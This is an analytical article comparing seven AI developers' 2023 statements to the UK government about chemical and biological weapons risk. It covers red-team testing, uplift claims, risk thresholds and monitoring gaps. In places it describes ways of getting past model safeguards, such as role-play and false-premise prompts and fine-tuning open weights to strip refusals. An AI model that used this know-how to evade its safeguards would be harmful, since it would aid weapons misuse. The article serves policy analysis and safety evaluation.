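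OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually used more than fifty. Their fields ranged from law to healthcare, and the company did not say how many worked on weapons. It chose people for their research or experience in a risk area, and acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. The experts tested several versions of the model, including an early one that followed instructions with very few safeguards, as the UK government later advised.

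The comparison with search engines is the closest thing to a measurement of uplift in the two companies' 2023 material, but OpenAI published almost nothing about how it was done. The testers picked the questions themselves. The system card does not give the number of questions, the average time saved, the method of checking accuracy or the number of cases meant by "in some cases". OpenAI also did not say whether the same person searched for the same answer both ways. If so, the second method had an advantage because the tester already knew what to look for.

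The system card also says that the model was most likely to be useful to people without formal scientific training. It could criticise and improve a user's plan for acquiring what a weapon required. That is closer than looking up facts to the troubleshooting that worried the UK government. The model could modify some known harmful compounds, but the red teamers could not get it to design new ones. Its answers were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and the longer ones contained more errors. OpenAI thought that factual errors could delay or sabotage an attacker, and noted that wrong answers often sounded convincing.

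OpenAI's response to the UK left out the advice on acquisition plans and the factual errors. It also did not mention that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model, or that their work was not a comprehensive evaluation.

In March 2023, Gaulkin (2023) published an independent account of the weapons experts who tested GPT-4 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Gaulkin interviewed Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who had spent about ten hours on the tests, mostly with a version that lacked safeguards. She worked on disinformation, hacking and the sabotage of military data, while other testers knew about chemical weapons or nuclear warheads. Kahn found the step-by-step detail of the answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming.

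Gaulkin also wrote that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim about saving several hours. The most likely explanation is that the testers compared them informally. If so, the time savings are better read as anecdotes from experts than as an experimental result.

Experts outside the project disagreed about how much saved time matters. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher on AI evaluation, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons, but he found the shortening of research time more worrying. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, noted that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials, such as developing an agent and finding a way to distribute it. Both views fit OpenAI's findings. Saving hours of reading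 is a small help to someone who still faces months of laboratory work, and OpenAI later put the risk from GPT-4 at slight "at most", as Anders reported in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (2024).

OpenAI also did not say in its response what it did with the results of its weapons-related tests. In its passage on hacking, it wrote that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious hacking requests and had expanded its monitoring. According to the system card, the company reduced the risks in many areas before release, but neither document shows how much less help the finished model gave with biological or chemical weapons.

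### The tests of DALL-E 3

OpenAI's second set of results concerned DALL-E 3, which makes images from written descriptions. DALL-E 3 was the company's first big release after the White House commitments. The commitments did not cover GPT-4, so the only weapons test OpenAI could report under them was the one for DALL-E 3.

The red teamers tried to produce diagrams and visual instructions for making or acquiring weapons in the same four domains, and found minimal risk. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), dated 3 October, gives three reasons: the images were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and a picture would not provide the materials or equipment. The testers found scientific errors in chemistry, biology and physics.

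The result is believable, but it combines the model's inaccuracy, which limits what it can do, with refusals, which come from safeguards that someone might get around. The testers used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT and through an API, each with its own safeguards, and OpenAI did not separate the effects. The inaccuracy was bad enough, though, that the safeguards may hardly have mattered. The system card thanks sixteen testers by name, but their work covered all the model's risks, including fake news photographs and sexual images, so probably only a few of them dealt with weapons.

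### Warning other companies

OpenAI had also started a working group to create a way for AI developers to tell one another in confidence when they discovered serious risks in their models. The group was part of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had set up that July. OpenAI wrote that the group would look first at national security subjects such as CBRN, along with abilities like self-replication and deception. Companies would share test results, lessons from red teaming and other evidence too risky to publish.

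The idea makes sense for biology. If one company finds that its model can help with a dangerous step, other companies' models of similar size probably can too, and a public warning might tell attackers where to look. But the response doesn't give a date for the scheme, specify what a company would have to report, or mention governments among the recipients. In July, Anthropic had described a similar process in which select government agencies would also receive the information. It also wanted impartial third parties to carry out national security tests.

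### A policy still to be written

OpenAI offered a plan rather than thresholds. It was setting up a team called Preparedness, which would write a policy covering tests, monitoring and "a spectrum of actions" against catastrophe. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a companion post OpenAI published for the summit, names the computer scientist Aleksander Madry as the team's head and CBRN as one of its four subjects. OpenAI's response lists chemical and biological threats among the risks the policy would track, but it does not describe a level of risk that would trigger any action. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* criticizes the response because it "does not commit them to anything". That criticism is fair, though OpenAI did not claim that the policy was finished.

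OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was the first such model, but it did not disclose the level or what the board had concluded from the weapons tests. The board had no authority over whether to train a model, so it could not have enforced a pause like Anthropic's.

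Sources give different names for OpenAI's planned policy. In the archived copy of the response, it is the "Preparedness Framework". But MIRI's commentary of 31 October 2023 quotes a sentence from OpenAI's page with the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The sentence is otherwise identical in the archived copy. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes a longer passage with "RDP" where the archived copy has "Preparedness Framework", and reviewers for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also used the earlier name.

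OpenAI must therefore have edited the page after the summit, probably in or after December 2023, when it published the finished document as the Preparedness Framework (Beta). The companion post supports this, since its main text still has the old name while a later addition about a competition has the new one.

The edit appears to have changed only the name. The passages that MIRI and the essay quoted otherwise match the archived text, and the accounts of the GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 tests closely follow system cards that OpenAI had published before the summit. But the archived copy is still dated 26 October, so a reader could easily assume that the Preparedness Framework existed by then. At the time of the summit, OpenAI had no published policy on what it would do if a model gave real help with a biological or chemical weapon.

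## What did Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection say?

The other five companies wrote far less about biological and chemical weapons than Anthropic and OpenAI did. Only Meta reported the result of a weapons test, in half a sentence. Google DeepMind and Inflection described work in progress. Microsoft promised to test models it might train in the future, and Amazon did not mention these weapons.

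### Google DeepMind's unfinished evaluations

Google DeepMind referred to biological weapons or biosecurity in five short passages of a long response, and to chemical weapons in only one of them. That passage, in the introduction, lists things that unnamed researchers believe future AI systems could plausibly do or help people do, such as deceive people, carry out cyberattacks and "develop weapons (e.g. biological, chemical)".

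Google DeepMind treated the danger as a future one, partly because of how it defined frontier AI. It used the term only for "a next generation" of models it was still expecting, whereas the UK government included the best models already on the market. By its own definition, Google DeepMind therefore had no frontier model to report on.

Google DeepMind was still developing dangerous capability evaluations in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means a model copying itself and surviving without human help. In its section on capability scaling, the company called this work its current priority and said it had built a team for it. In the section on evaluations, it said it was only "scoping" the tests for future launches, which suggests that it had not yet settled what to test. Its evaluations of the language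 models people were already using focused on content safety, fairness and inclusion.

Google DeepMind also thought it "unlikely these methods will be needed for today's models", referring to all the precautions it was preparing, including dangerous capability evaluations and tighter security. This may well have been true of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but the company gave no evidence for it and had not finished the evaluations that could have provided some. OpenAI's testers had already saved hours of research with GPT-4, and Anthropic's experts had sometimes received expert-level answers from its model, which seems reason enough to test current models.

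The fifth passage is in the section on vulnerabilities and misuse. Google DeepMind said that bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, could reveal cases where a model helps a user with "a highly dangerous task (e.g. assemble a bioweapon)", but it gave this as an example of what bounties in general can find. Google had extended its own scheme to AI faults, but Google DeepMind did not confirm that reporting help with a weapon would earn a reward. Bounties also suit software better than biology, because people can show that a security hole works but usually can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen are right, and shouldn't try them to find out.

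Google DeepMind may have alluded to biology again. It wrote that some members of the Frontier Model Forum had worked with specialists and found "capabilities, trends, and mitigations in an area of security concern", and that this research could serve as a case study for confidential sharing between companies. It did not name the members or the area. The area was probably biology, because the description closely matches the biology tests that Anthropic had described publicly in July.

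The response has much more on the benefits of AI in biology. Its closing section describes AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the prospect of AI that helps design new proteins for drugs. The UK's discussion paper had named such design tools as a possible source of danger, but Google DeepMind did not discuss their misuse in this passage. It mentioned elsewhere that it had consulted outside experts about risks when it released the AlphaFold database.

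### Google DeepMind's risk categories

Google DeepMind had no risk thresholds yet. It was "exploring" a system that would sort models into categories of potential risk and recommend safeguards for each. The process would work like this:

1. Before training, staff would put a model in a category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models already assessed, and would allow some margin for error.
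2. During training, they would check that the model was not doing significantly better than expected. Models in some categories might need safeguards at this stage.
3. After training, the safeguards for the model's category would apply by default. Anyone who wanted to relax them could ask an expert committee, which would look at evaluations, red teaming and other evidence.

Models in the lowest categories would go through the company's existing procedures. Those in higher categories might also need strict security, tracking of where the model and its derivatives were being used so the company could withdraw them, an internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities, and disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders".

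The default in the third step is the best part of Google DeepMind's proposal. A model in a high category would keep its safeguards until evidence showed it could do without them, whereas Anthropic's policy treated a model as ASL-2 until tests indicated a greater risk. Google DeepMind's approach is more cautious when good tests are scarce, as they were in biology, provided the model's initial category is high enough.

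Google DeepMind's staff might put a model in the wrong category, because they would choose the category from a forecast of the model's performance. The company noted that the most advanced models can show abilities that smaller ones lack, and that developers sometimes discover these only after release. The forecast could therefore miss a sudden gain in virology. The first models assessed would also have no assessed predecessors to compare with. The company said that a model's category could change, but the only procedure it described for changing it after training was for relaxing safeguards.

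The list of safeguards does not include a pause. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders, could recommend against continuing with a model, but the company did not specify any finding, in biology or elsewhere, that would lead the council to do so. Its reason for not setting a safety threshold was that deciding when a model is "safe enough", and which kinds of knowledge are too risky for a model to give out, involves value judgements that someone has to make "in a legitimate way". This is a fair point about who should decide, but in the meantime Google DeepMind would still be making those judgements each time it released a model, and nobody outside the company would know what they were.

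### Tests in a wet lab

Google DeepMind also wrote that some real-world tests face "practical and legal obstacles", and gave the example of a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle chemicals, cells or living organisms. It made this point about evaluations in general, but the problem is especially serious for weapons. The most direct way to measure whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would be to have volunteers try to make one, half with the model and half without. That would be dangerous and, in many countries, illegal. Hacking is easier to test because evaluators can build a test network for the model to attack.

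Developers therefore have to use substitutes. They can have volunteers work with a harmless organism that requires similar techniques, which is slow and expensive, or use written questions, which are cheap but test only the model's knowledge. Someone who has never worked in a lab may fail there even with good instructions, so a high score on a written test can overstate the danger. Written tests can also miss some kinds of help, such as spotting a mistake in a photograph of a failed experiment.

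### Meta's half-sentence

Meta wrote that it had run "specific tests" of whether its models could help produce weapons, "e.g. nuclear, biological, chemical, and cyber", and that "findings on these topics were marginal and were mitigated". In the copy of the response with section headings, this sentence is under model evaluations and red teaming, at the end of a paragraph on tests of whether Llama 2 would help with crimes such as human trafficking. Meta wrote nothing else about biological or chemical weapons.

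"Marginal" could mean that Llama 2 gave very little help, or that it gave real help in only a few cases. Meta also did not specify a baseline, so the help may have been marginal compared with a search engine or with everything a weapon requires. Meta used the same word for four kinds of weapon, although a model is unlikely to be equally good at writing malicious code and at virology. The red teamers were employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors, and Meta did not mention any biologists or chemists among them.

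Meta referred readers to its Llama 2 research paper for details of its safety work. According to Meta's summary, the paper covers criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. The closest the summary comes to weapons is terrorism, which it gives as an example of criminal activity. It also lists ways of attacking the model, such as misspelt requests, false premises and role play. These attacks test how firmly the model refuses requests, not how much its answers would help.

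Meta's response also describes a public event at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2023, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies. The event was probably too broad for Meta to learn much about weapons from it, and it took place after Llama 2 had become available for download in July.

Meta's claim is still plausible. On 1 November, participants in a summit discussion on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made it slightly easier to design biological or chemical weapons, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so its effect should have been smaller. However, "marginal" and "slightly easier" are vague enough to describe the same size of effect, and a small effect is harder to manage in a model that anyone can download.

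### Why mitigation means less for an open-weight model

Meta's main safeguard was safety fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights, and the model keeps most of what it learned earlier. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model again on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

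Other safeguards work only if a company hosts the model. Microsoft switched on a content filter by default for the copies of Llama 2 that it hosted. Amazon also offered Llama 2, through a service that had filters for prompts and replies. Neither company's filters would have affected someone running Llama 2 on their own computer. Inflection (2023), explaining why it guarded its own models against theft, wrote that leaked models can be "easily repurposed for malicious purposes". The same applies to a model whose developer gives it away.

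The case for releasing Llama 2 therefore depended on Meta's weapons findings being "marginal", and calling them "mitigated" added very little. Removing the safeguards would not make the model much more dangerous if it gave negligible help without them. But if it gave real help, training it to refuse would have protected people only from users who didn't bother to undo that training. Meta did not explain whether the weapons findings applied to the model before or after safety training. It also did not mention trying to make the model better at biology through further training. A determined user could do this, and the UK government suggested allowing outside testers to do it.

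Meta could not have recalled Llama 2 if it had later turned out to be better at chemistry than the testers thought. Meta had a licence that banned certain uses and an email address for reporting violations. It also promised to guard the weights of its unreleased frontier models as core intellectual property, but that promise stops applying to a model once Meta releases it.

### Meta's case for openness

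Meta defended open release in the section on vulnerabilities. It had published more than a thousand models and software frameworks over the previous decade, and it argued that thousands of outside contributors find and fix risks faster than one company could. It also wrote that openness lets academics and civil society check whether models perform as society expects.

This argument comes from open-source software, where the approach has worked well. Someone finds a flaw, the maintainers correct it, and users install the new version. With open weights, the last step can fail because someone planning an attack would keep the old version of Llama 2, though a hospital would probably install a safer one.

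Open release has an advantage for chem-bio testing. Any biosecurity researcher could strip the safeguards from Llama 2 and test its chem-bio capabilities without Meta's permission, using their own questions. Outsiders had no comparable access to GPT-4, so they could check Meta's claim, which was a single adjective, more thoroughly than OpenAI's several paragraphs. But they could test Llama 2 only after its release, when a bad result could no longer stop it. The advantage is therefore greatest for models that are clearly too weak to help with a weapon, and it shrinks as models improve.

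Meta acknowledged that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but it gave no criterion for deciding which models were inappropriate and did not connect the remark to its weapons tests.

### Microsoft's one word

Microsoft's 24-page response contains the word "biosecurity" once. In its section on evaluations and red teaming, the company wrote that it was preparing to have independent experts test any new and highly capable models that it might train itself. The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, "including related to biosecurity and cybersecurity". The response does not mention chemical weapons. Microsoft wrote almost nothing about biological risk, and only in relation to models that did not yet exist, but Matthew Gray's remark in MIRI's commentary that the company did not mention it is not quite right.

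For existing frontier models, Microsoft relied on OpenAI, whose models it also sold access to through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft asked readers to take its response together with OpenAI's, which covers weapons through tests of GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. On when a company would stop, Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy", so its answer to the government's first question relied partly on an unfinished policy. OpenAI later renamed that policy the Preparedness Framework, and the older name in Microsoft's document is further evidence that OpenAI edited its own page after the summit.

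This division of labour makes some sense, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 and had already recruited weapons experts to test it, so a second set of tests on the same model might have added little. But Microsoft had built GPT-4 into Bing Chat, which also searched the web. OpenAI's testers had compared GPT-4 with search engines, but Bing Chat combined the two, which might help a user more than either one alone. Microsoft described several rounds of red teaming on Bing Chat, some with OpenAI and some on its own. It also described measuring harmful content and successful attempts to get past the safeguards, but it reported no results on weapons.

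Microsoft's abuse monitoring had a gap that could let chemical or biological misuse go unnoticed. When Azure customers used OpenAI's models, Microsoft stored their prompts and the outputs for up to 30 days. Approved customers could have this monitoring switched off if they promised to limit themselves to specific uses. A bank or hospital might have good reasons to want that, but Microsoft would then have to trust the customer to notice if one of its users was asking about nerve agents.

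### The Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board came closest, in Microsoft's response, to a mechanism that could stop a release. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff then documented how each company had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The review also covered attempts to discover what the model could do. Microsoft then reviewed each finished product separately.

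According to OpenAI, the board had to approve either company's decisions to deploy such models. Microsoft wrote only that the companies reviewed them. If OpenAI was right, each company had given the other a say over its products, which is unusual between businesses that also compete. Neither response names the board's members, explains what happened when the companies disagreed, or gives an example of a model it delayed or rejected.

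The board's capability levels also differed from the risk thresholds the UK government had in mind. The levels determined when a review took place, and the companies did not publish any level of risk at which the board would reject a model. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon would have gone to the board, which could then have approved it.

Later reporting casts doubt on how much the board constrained Microsoft. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in the *New Yorker*, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. OpenAI only began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August of that year, so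 members of the public may have used the model before the weapons tests were complete.

Microsoft did not mention this in 2023, when it cited GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed. Both accounts can be true, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 between the Indian test and the public launch in March 2023. But if the *New Yorker*'s account is accurate, Microsoft left out the most important fact about how the process had worked.

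A second episode may involve the same board. In May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Under Threat of Perjury*, an article by Harrison Dupré (2026) for the technology site Futurism, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Harrison Dupré called the board internal, so it may not be the one OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

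### Amazon

Amazon wrote nothing about biological or chemical weapons. The word "weapon" appears once in its response, in a list of forbidden uses in the section on identifying AI-generated material. The list bans using AI to "perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control", which refers to autonomous weapons such as armed drones. Other items ban harming people and deliberately bypassing safety filters. These would cover someone planning a poisoning, but only in very general terms.

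Amazon made one claim broad enough to include biology, that its own Titan language models "do not pose added safety risks" compared with a baseline such as internet access alone. It tested this by asking whether a model increased the likelihood or severity of the harm a malicious person could cause. This is a good definition of uplift, and a clearer one than most of the other companies gave. However, Amazon did not mention applying it to weapons, and it published no tasks or scores. When its developers lacked the expertise to assess a risk, they turned to Amazon's own security specialists or to outside red-teaming firms, and Amazon did not mention any scientists.

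The claim is also stronger than any made by Anthropic or OpenAI, which had both found that their models helped a little. Titan may have been less capable. Its text models were also available only to selected customers in a trial, which limited the opportunity for misuse. Still, it is hard to establish that a model adds no biological risk without examining that risk specifically.

Amazon's reply to the UK described its red teaming but left out any reference to biology. This is odd because Amazon's public statement on the White House commitments that summer had promised red teaming on "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas".

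Amazon's monitoring was also poorly suited to this kind of misuse. Bedrock, the service through which it offered Titan, protected customers' privacy by not storing prompts or replies. Automatic classifiers screened the text as it passed through, and Amazon could look for patterns in their results, ask customers about their use and suspend them. But planning a weapon would probably take many questions that each looked harmless, and if one eventually looked suspicious, Amazon would have had no transcript of the earlier ones to check. Bedrock also carried Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's policy required keeping prompts and outputs for at least 30 days once a model reached ASL-3, so the two companies would have had to change something before offering such a model there.

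### Inflection

AGORA dates Inflection's response to 30 October, three days after the government announced the others. The response is short, but it mentions these weapons twice, both times in the section on evaluations and red teaming.

Inflection wrote that it was building teams of specialist red teamers, whose work so far had included "an effort investigating whether our models present a biosecurity risk". It did not report the findings or say whether the work was complete. It added that an expansion of these teams to cover CBRN risks, among others, was "now underway". Since CBRN includes biology, the expansion probably meant more biology tests as well as the first tests on chemical weapons, but the statement is too brief to be sure.

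Inflection may have had less reason than its larger rivals to worry about biological and chemical weapons, because its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be an empathetic companion. The other specialists the company mentioned were mental health professionals who checked how Pi handled sensitive conversations. An empathetic chatbot can still know a good deal of biology, however, because its knowledge comes mostly from early training data, while its manner is mostly shaped in the final stages of training.

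Inflection went further than the other four companies on releases. It stated that a model that failed its internal evaluations could not be launched, and that its safety team was independent of the product teams and could delay or scrap a feature. Amazon's response came closest, with a requirement to deal with significant security risks before launching a service, but this was part of penetration testing, not the tests of what a model might tell its users. Inflection kept its evaluation standards private. It said they covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, but did not say whether they covered weapons, so a model might have passed without being asked about pathogens.

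Inflection's safety team also watched for misuse around the clock, with "tripwire" systems that alerted staff to unusual behaviour such as systematic attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. These systems would catch a clumsy attacker more easily than one who asked ordinary-sounding questions over several weeks. The company planned a longer technical paper on safety. Of the five companies, only Inflection is missing from METR's list of developers that have since published a frontier safety policy.

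## How specific were the seven responses?

Six questions help to compare what the companies wrote about biological and chemical weapons:

1. Did the company name either kind of weapon?
2. Did it describe a test of whether its models could help with them?
3. Did it report a result?
4. Did it set a risk threshold that covers them?
5. Did it tie an action to that threshold, such as a pause?
6. Could an outsider check what it claimed?

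The answers in the table are this reference's interpretation. They are based only on the responses, so they don't count Anthropic's blog post of July 2023 or, in Microsoft's case, OpenAI's tests. "Partly" means the company wrote something relevant but left it unfinished or too vague to settle the question.

| Company | Weapons named | Test | Result | Threshold | Action | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
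| Amazon | Neither | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Biological | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Both | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Inflection | Both | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Meta | Both | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Microsoft | Biological | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Both | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

### The doubtful cells

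The first-column entries for Microsoft and Inflection rest on a generous reading. Microsoft wrote only of "biosecurity", and Inflection of biosecurity and CBRN "risks". Neither used the word "weapon", but the context makes it clear enough that they meant weapons.

Amazon's row gives it no credit for a biology test or result because the company never mentioned biology. Amazon did claim that its Titan models added no safety risk compared with the internet alone, and if its staff checked biology before writing that, it had both a test and a result. But crediting a company with a finding about a danger it never mentioned would reward the vaguest claims most.

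Anthropic gets a "partly" for a result because it said Claude appeared to be ASL-2. It defined that level partly by whether a model's bioweapon instructions are useful, so the rating implies a finding about biology, but Anthropic didn't explain how it reached that finding. It gets a "partly" for a test because it had hired an outside contractor to look for misuse relevant to national security, which may or may not have included biology. If the July blog post were counted, both cells would be "yes" and Anthropic would fall short only on outside checks.

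The capability levels that triggered a review by Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board don't count as risk thresholds here, because they triggered nothing else. OpenAI also promised to keep updating its assessment of "current frontier model risk levels", which suggests that it had levels in mind, but it didn't state them. Inflection gets "partly" because a model that failed the company's internal standards could not launch. A stricter reader would give it "no", since the standards were private and may not have covered weapons. Google DeepMind was still exploring the idea of guidelines that would match evaluation results to safeguards. Had it adopted them, they could have earned it a "yes" for both threshold and action.

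The last column was the hardest to fill in. GPT-4 and Claude were publicly available, so anyone could have asked a chatbot and a search engine the same question, but the safeguards would have interfered with the comparison. Meta's claim was slightly easier to test because researchers could remove the safeguards from Llama 2, but they still could not have disproved it, because almost any result is compatible with "marginal".

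### Biology first, chemistry in lists

No company discussed chemical weapons separately. They appear only in lists of dangers or as part of the abbreviation CBRN. Four companies discussed biology separately. Anthropic used biological weapons as its example of deliberate catastrophe, Google DeepMind and Microsoft planned biosecurity tests, and Inflection looked into biosecurity before turning to CBRN as a whole.

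OpenAI didn't break down its finding about saved research time by type of weapon, so all of the saved hours might have come from questions about nuclear material. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from it about whether GPT-4 could help someone poison people.

Governments also put biology ahead of chemistry. President Biden's executive order on AI came out three days after the companies published. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the order made developers report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a lower level of computing power than any other kind of model. CSIS also expected countries to agree fairly easily on biological safety measures because, it said, everyone represented at Bletchley belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. Israel attended, however, and has never joined the convention. Treaty membership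 can't explain why chemistry came second, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has even more members.

The companies did not explain the priority in their responses. Anthropic did so two years later, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which gives two reasons. The first is severity, because a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to infect, whereas other weapons have more local effects. The second is that the physical obstacles have shrunk. Making DNA to order has become cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits, and ordinary laboratory equipment is easy to get. With materials less of a problem, the knowledge a chatbot provides matters more.

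Anthropic also argued that a model, unlike a website, can help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. That is true, but it is equally true of procedures in chemistry.

One objection to the priority is that biology depends on practical skill that nobody can pick up from text, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic had eight people follow basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and the rest with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. The good performance is also evidence against uplift, because novices who can manage with a search engine have less need of a model. The trial was too small and its tasks too easy to strongly support either conclusion.

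A second objection is that a chemical attack may be more likely. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried and failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It then made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. This is only one case, but it suggests that a moderately capable group may find chemistry easier. If so, the first attack in which a chatbot makes a real difference could well be chemical, even if the worst imaginable attack is biological.

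The severity argument is a good reason to test biology first, especially for a company like Anthropic whose policy was about thousands of deaths, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing about chemistry. Anthropic was still prioritizing biology in 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. They were meant for CBRN weapons in general, but the company described biological weapons as a major initial focus of both the tests and the safeguards.

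### Training data

The responses were weakest on training data. In *Emerging Processes*, the UK Government had suggested that developers work with biosecurity experts to search their data for information about making weapons, but no company described doing this.

OpenAI came closest to listing what it removed: hate speech, adult content, spam, and sites that mainly collect personal information. It gave these as examples, so it may have used other filters, but a filter for pathogen research would have been an obvious one to mention to a government worried about biological attacks. OpenAI also avoided material behind paywalls. This would have kept out some scientific papers by accident, though plenty of virology is free to read.

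Google DeepMind had the best procedure for reviewing datasets. Staff who wanted to use a dataset had to send a request to a special data team, which started a review of the data's "origins, content and licence". Researchers, lawyers and specialists in ethics and security contributed, and the team could have the data filtered before use. Because the review already covered content, adding a question about dangerous biology would have been easy, but the only purpose the company gave for filtering was to comply with the law.

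Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought Anthropic had misread the question about training data as one about its users' data. They found nothing in its answer about how the company collected or audited its training data, or how it dealt with risks from that data.

The other four companies did not do much better:

- Amazon reviewed datasets for "possible bias, toxicity, legal, and other quality considerations". In its section on misuse, it added that it tried to screen out data that could compromise the safety of its models. This is the nearest any company came to the government's idea, but Amazon didn't explain which data it meant.
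- Meta left out its own users' data and websites known for personal details about private individuals. Llama 2 learned from two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the only review of them that Meta described was about privacy.
- Microsoft's rules covered whether data was suitable, inclusive and representative of how people would use a system. Much of the rest of its answer was about privacy and copyright. Microsoft may have had little say over what went into the models it got from OpenAI.
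- Inflection's lawyers reviewed all training data together with the chief executive. That is a high level of attention, but not from the biosecurity experts the government had recommended.

The companies have a partial excuse, because the government's question about data did not mention weapons and most of the answers follow the question closely. But the answers show that none of the companies considered training data a biosecurity matter worth raising unprompted, even though several raised biosecurity elsewhere.

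The omission matters most for Meta, because filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a developer releases a model's weights. To restore the filtered knowledge, a user would have to find the material and train the model on it, which requires some of the expertise the user hoped to get from the model.

Amazon and Microsoft also didn't describe checking customers' data for dangerous content, although the government had suggested doing so. Amazon let customers make a private copy of some models and train it further on their own material, and Microsoft's customers could also adapt OpenAI's models. Both companies wrote at length about keeping this material confidential. A customer who trained a model on virology papers could perhaps have restored dangerous knowledge that a careful developer had removed.

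The companies lacked internal checks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who reviewed every company except Inflection, found that none had invited outside experts to assess its training data.

### Results without a threshold

OpenAI and Meta reported results without setting a threshold. Anthropic set one, but its response included no test results, and applying its definitions to GPT-4 wouldn't give a clear answer. OpenAI found that the model mostly gave people public information, which points to ASL-2. But people got that information faster than from a search engine and in a form a non-expert could understand, which might count as an increase in risk and so point to ASL-3. Anthropic didn't specify in its summary how much weight to give speed, so careful readers could disagree about how to classify even the best-documented result in the seven responses.

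### What secrecy can excuse

The companies' best defence is that publishing details about weapons tests is dangerous. From a list of questions that a model answered correctly and incorrectly, an attacker would learn what to ask and which advice to ignore. Prompts that got past the safeguards would be even more useful to an attacker. Anthropic had withheld such details as too sensitive, and OpenAI wanted a confidential channel between companies for the same reason. Inflection warned that leaks of its safety methods could help people exploit its models.

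There is also a scientific reason to keep test questions private. Google DeepMind pointed out that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. Public questions could end up in a model's training data, and developers could train a model to do badly on them without removing the underlying knowledge. Google DeepMind kept some evaluations away from the teams that built its models, presumably to avoid these problems.

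These arguments apply to the questions, answers and prompts, and to the particular steps in making a weapon where a model was strong or weak. They don't apply to the other missing details. A company could have given the number of testers, their fields and the hours they spent without helping anyone make a weapon. Names are different, because testers may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The company could also have said what it compared the model with and what it would do if the result was bad.

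Thresholds are slightly harder to specify safely. A threshold such as "The model can explain how to complete this step for this pathogen" would reveal which step is difficult. But a threshold can leave out the step and still specify the user, the baseline and the size of the improvement, none of which explains how to make a weapon. The UK government thought that companies might publish their thresholds so that outsiders could scrutinise them.

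The companies' later conduct weakens the defence further. METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for its first survey in 2024, and cited help with biological weapons as an example. Even Amazon, which had named no such weapons in 2023, has since published a threshold for models that could guide malicious people in developing and deploying CBRN weapons. If these thresholds were safe to publish later, secrecy was probably not the main reason companies left them out in 2023. More likely, most companies hadn't written any.

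Anthropic has also shown that a company can describe a weapons test in some detail. Its 2025 article covers trials in which volunteers had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed scoring guide. Anthropic published the scores and the number of critical errors but not the plans, and it supported making it normal practice to publish such results.

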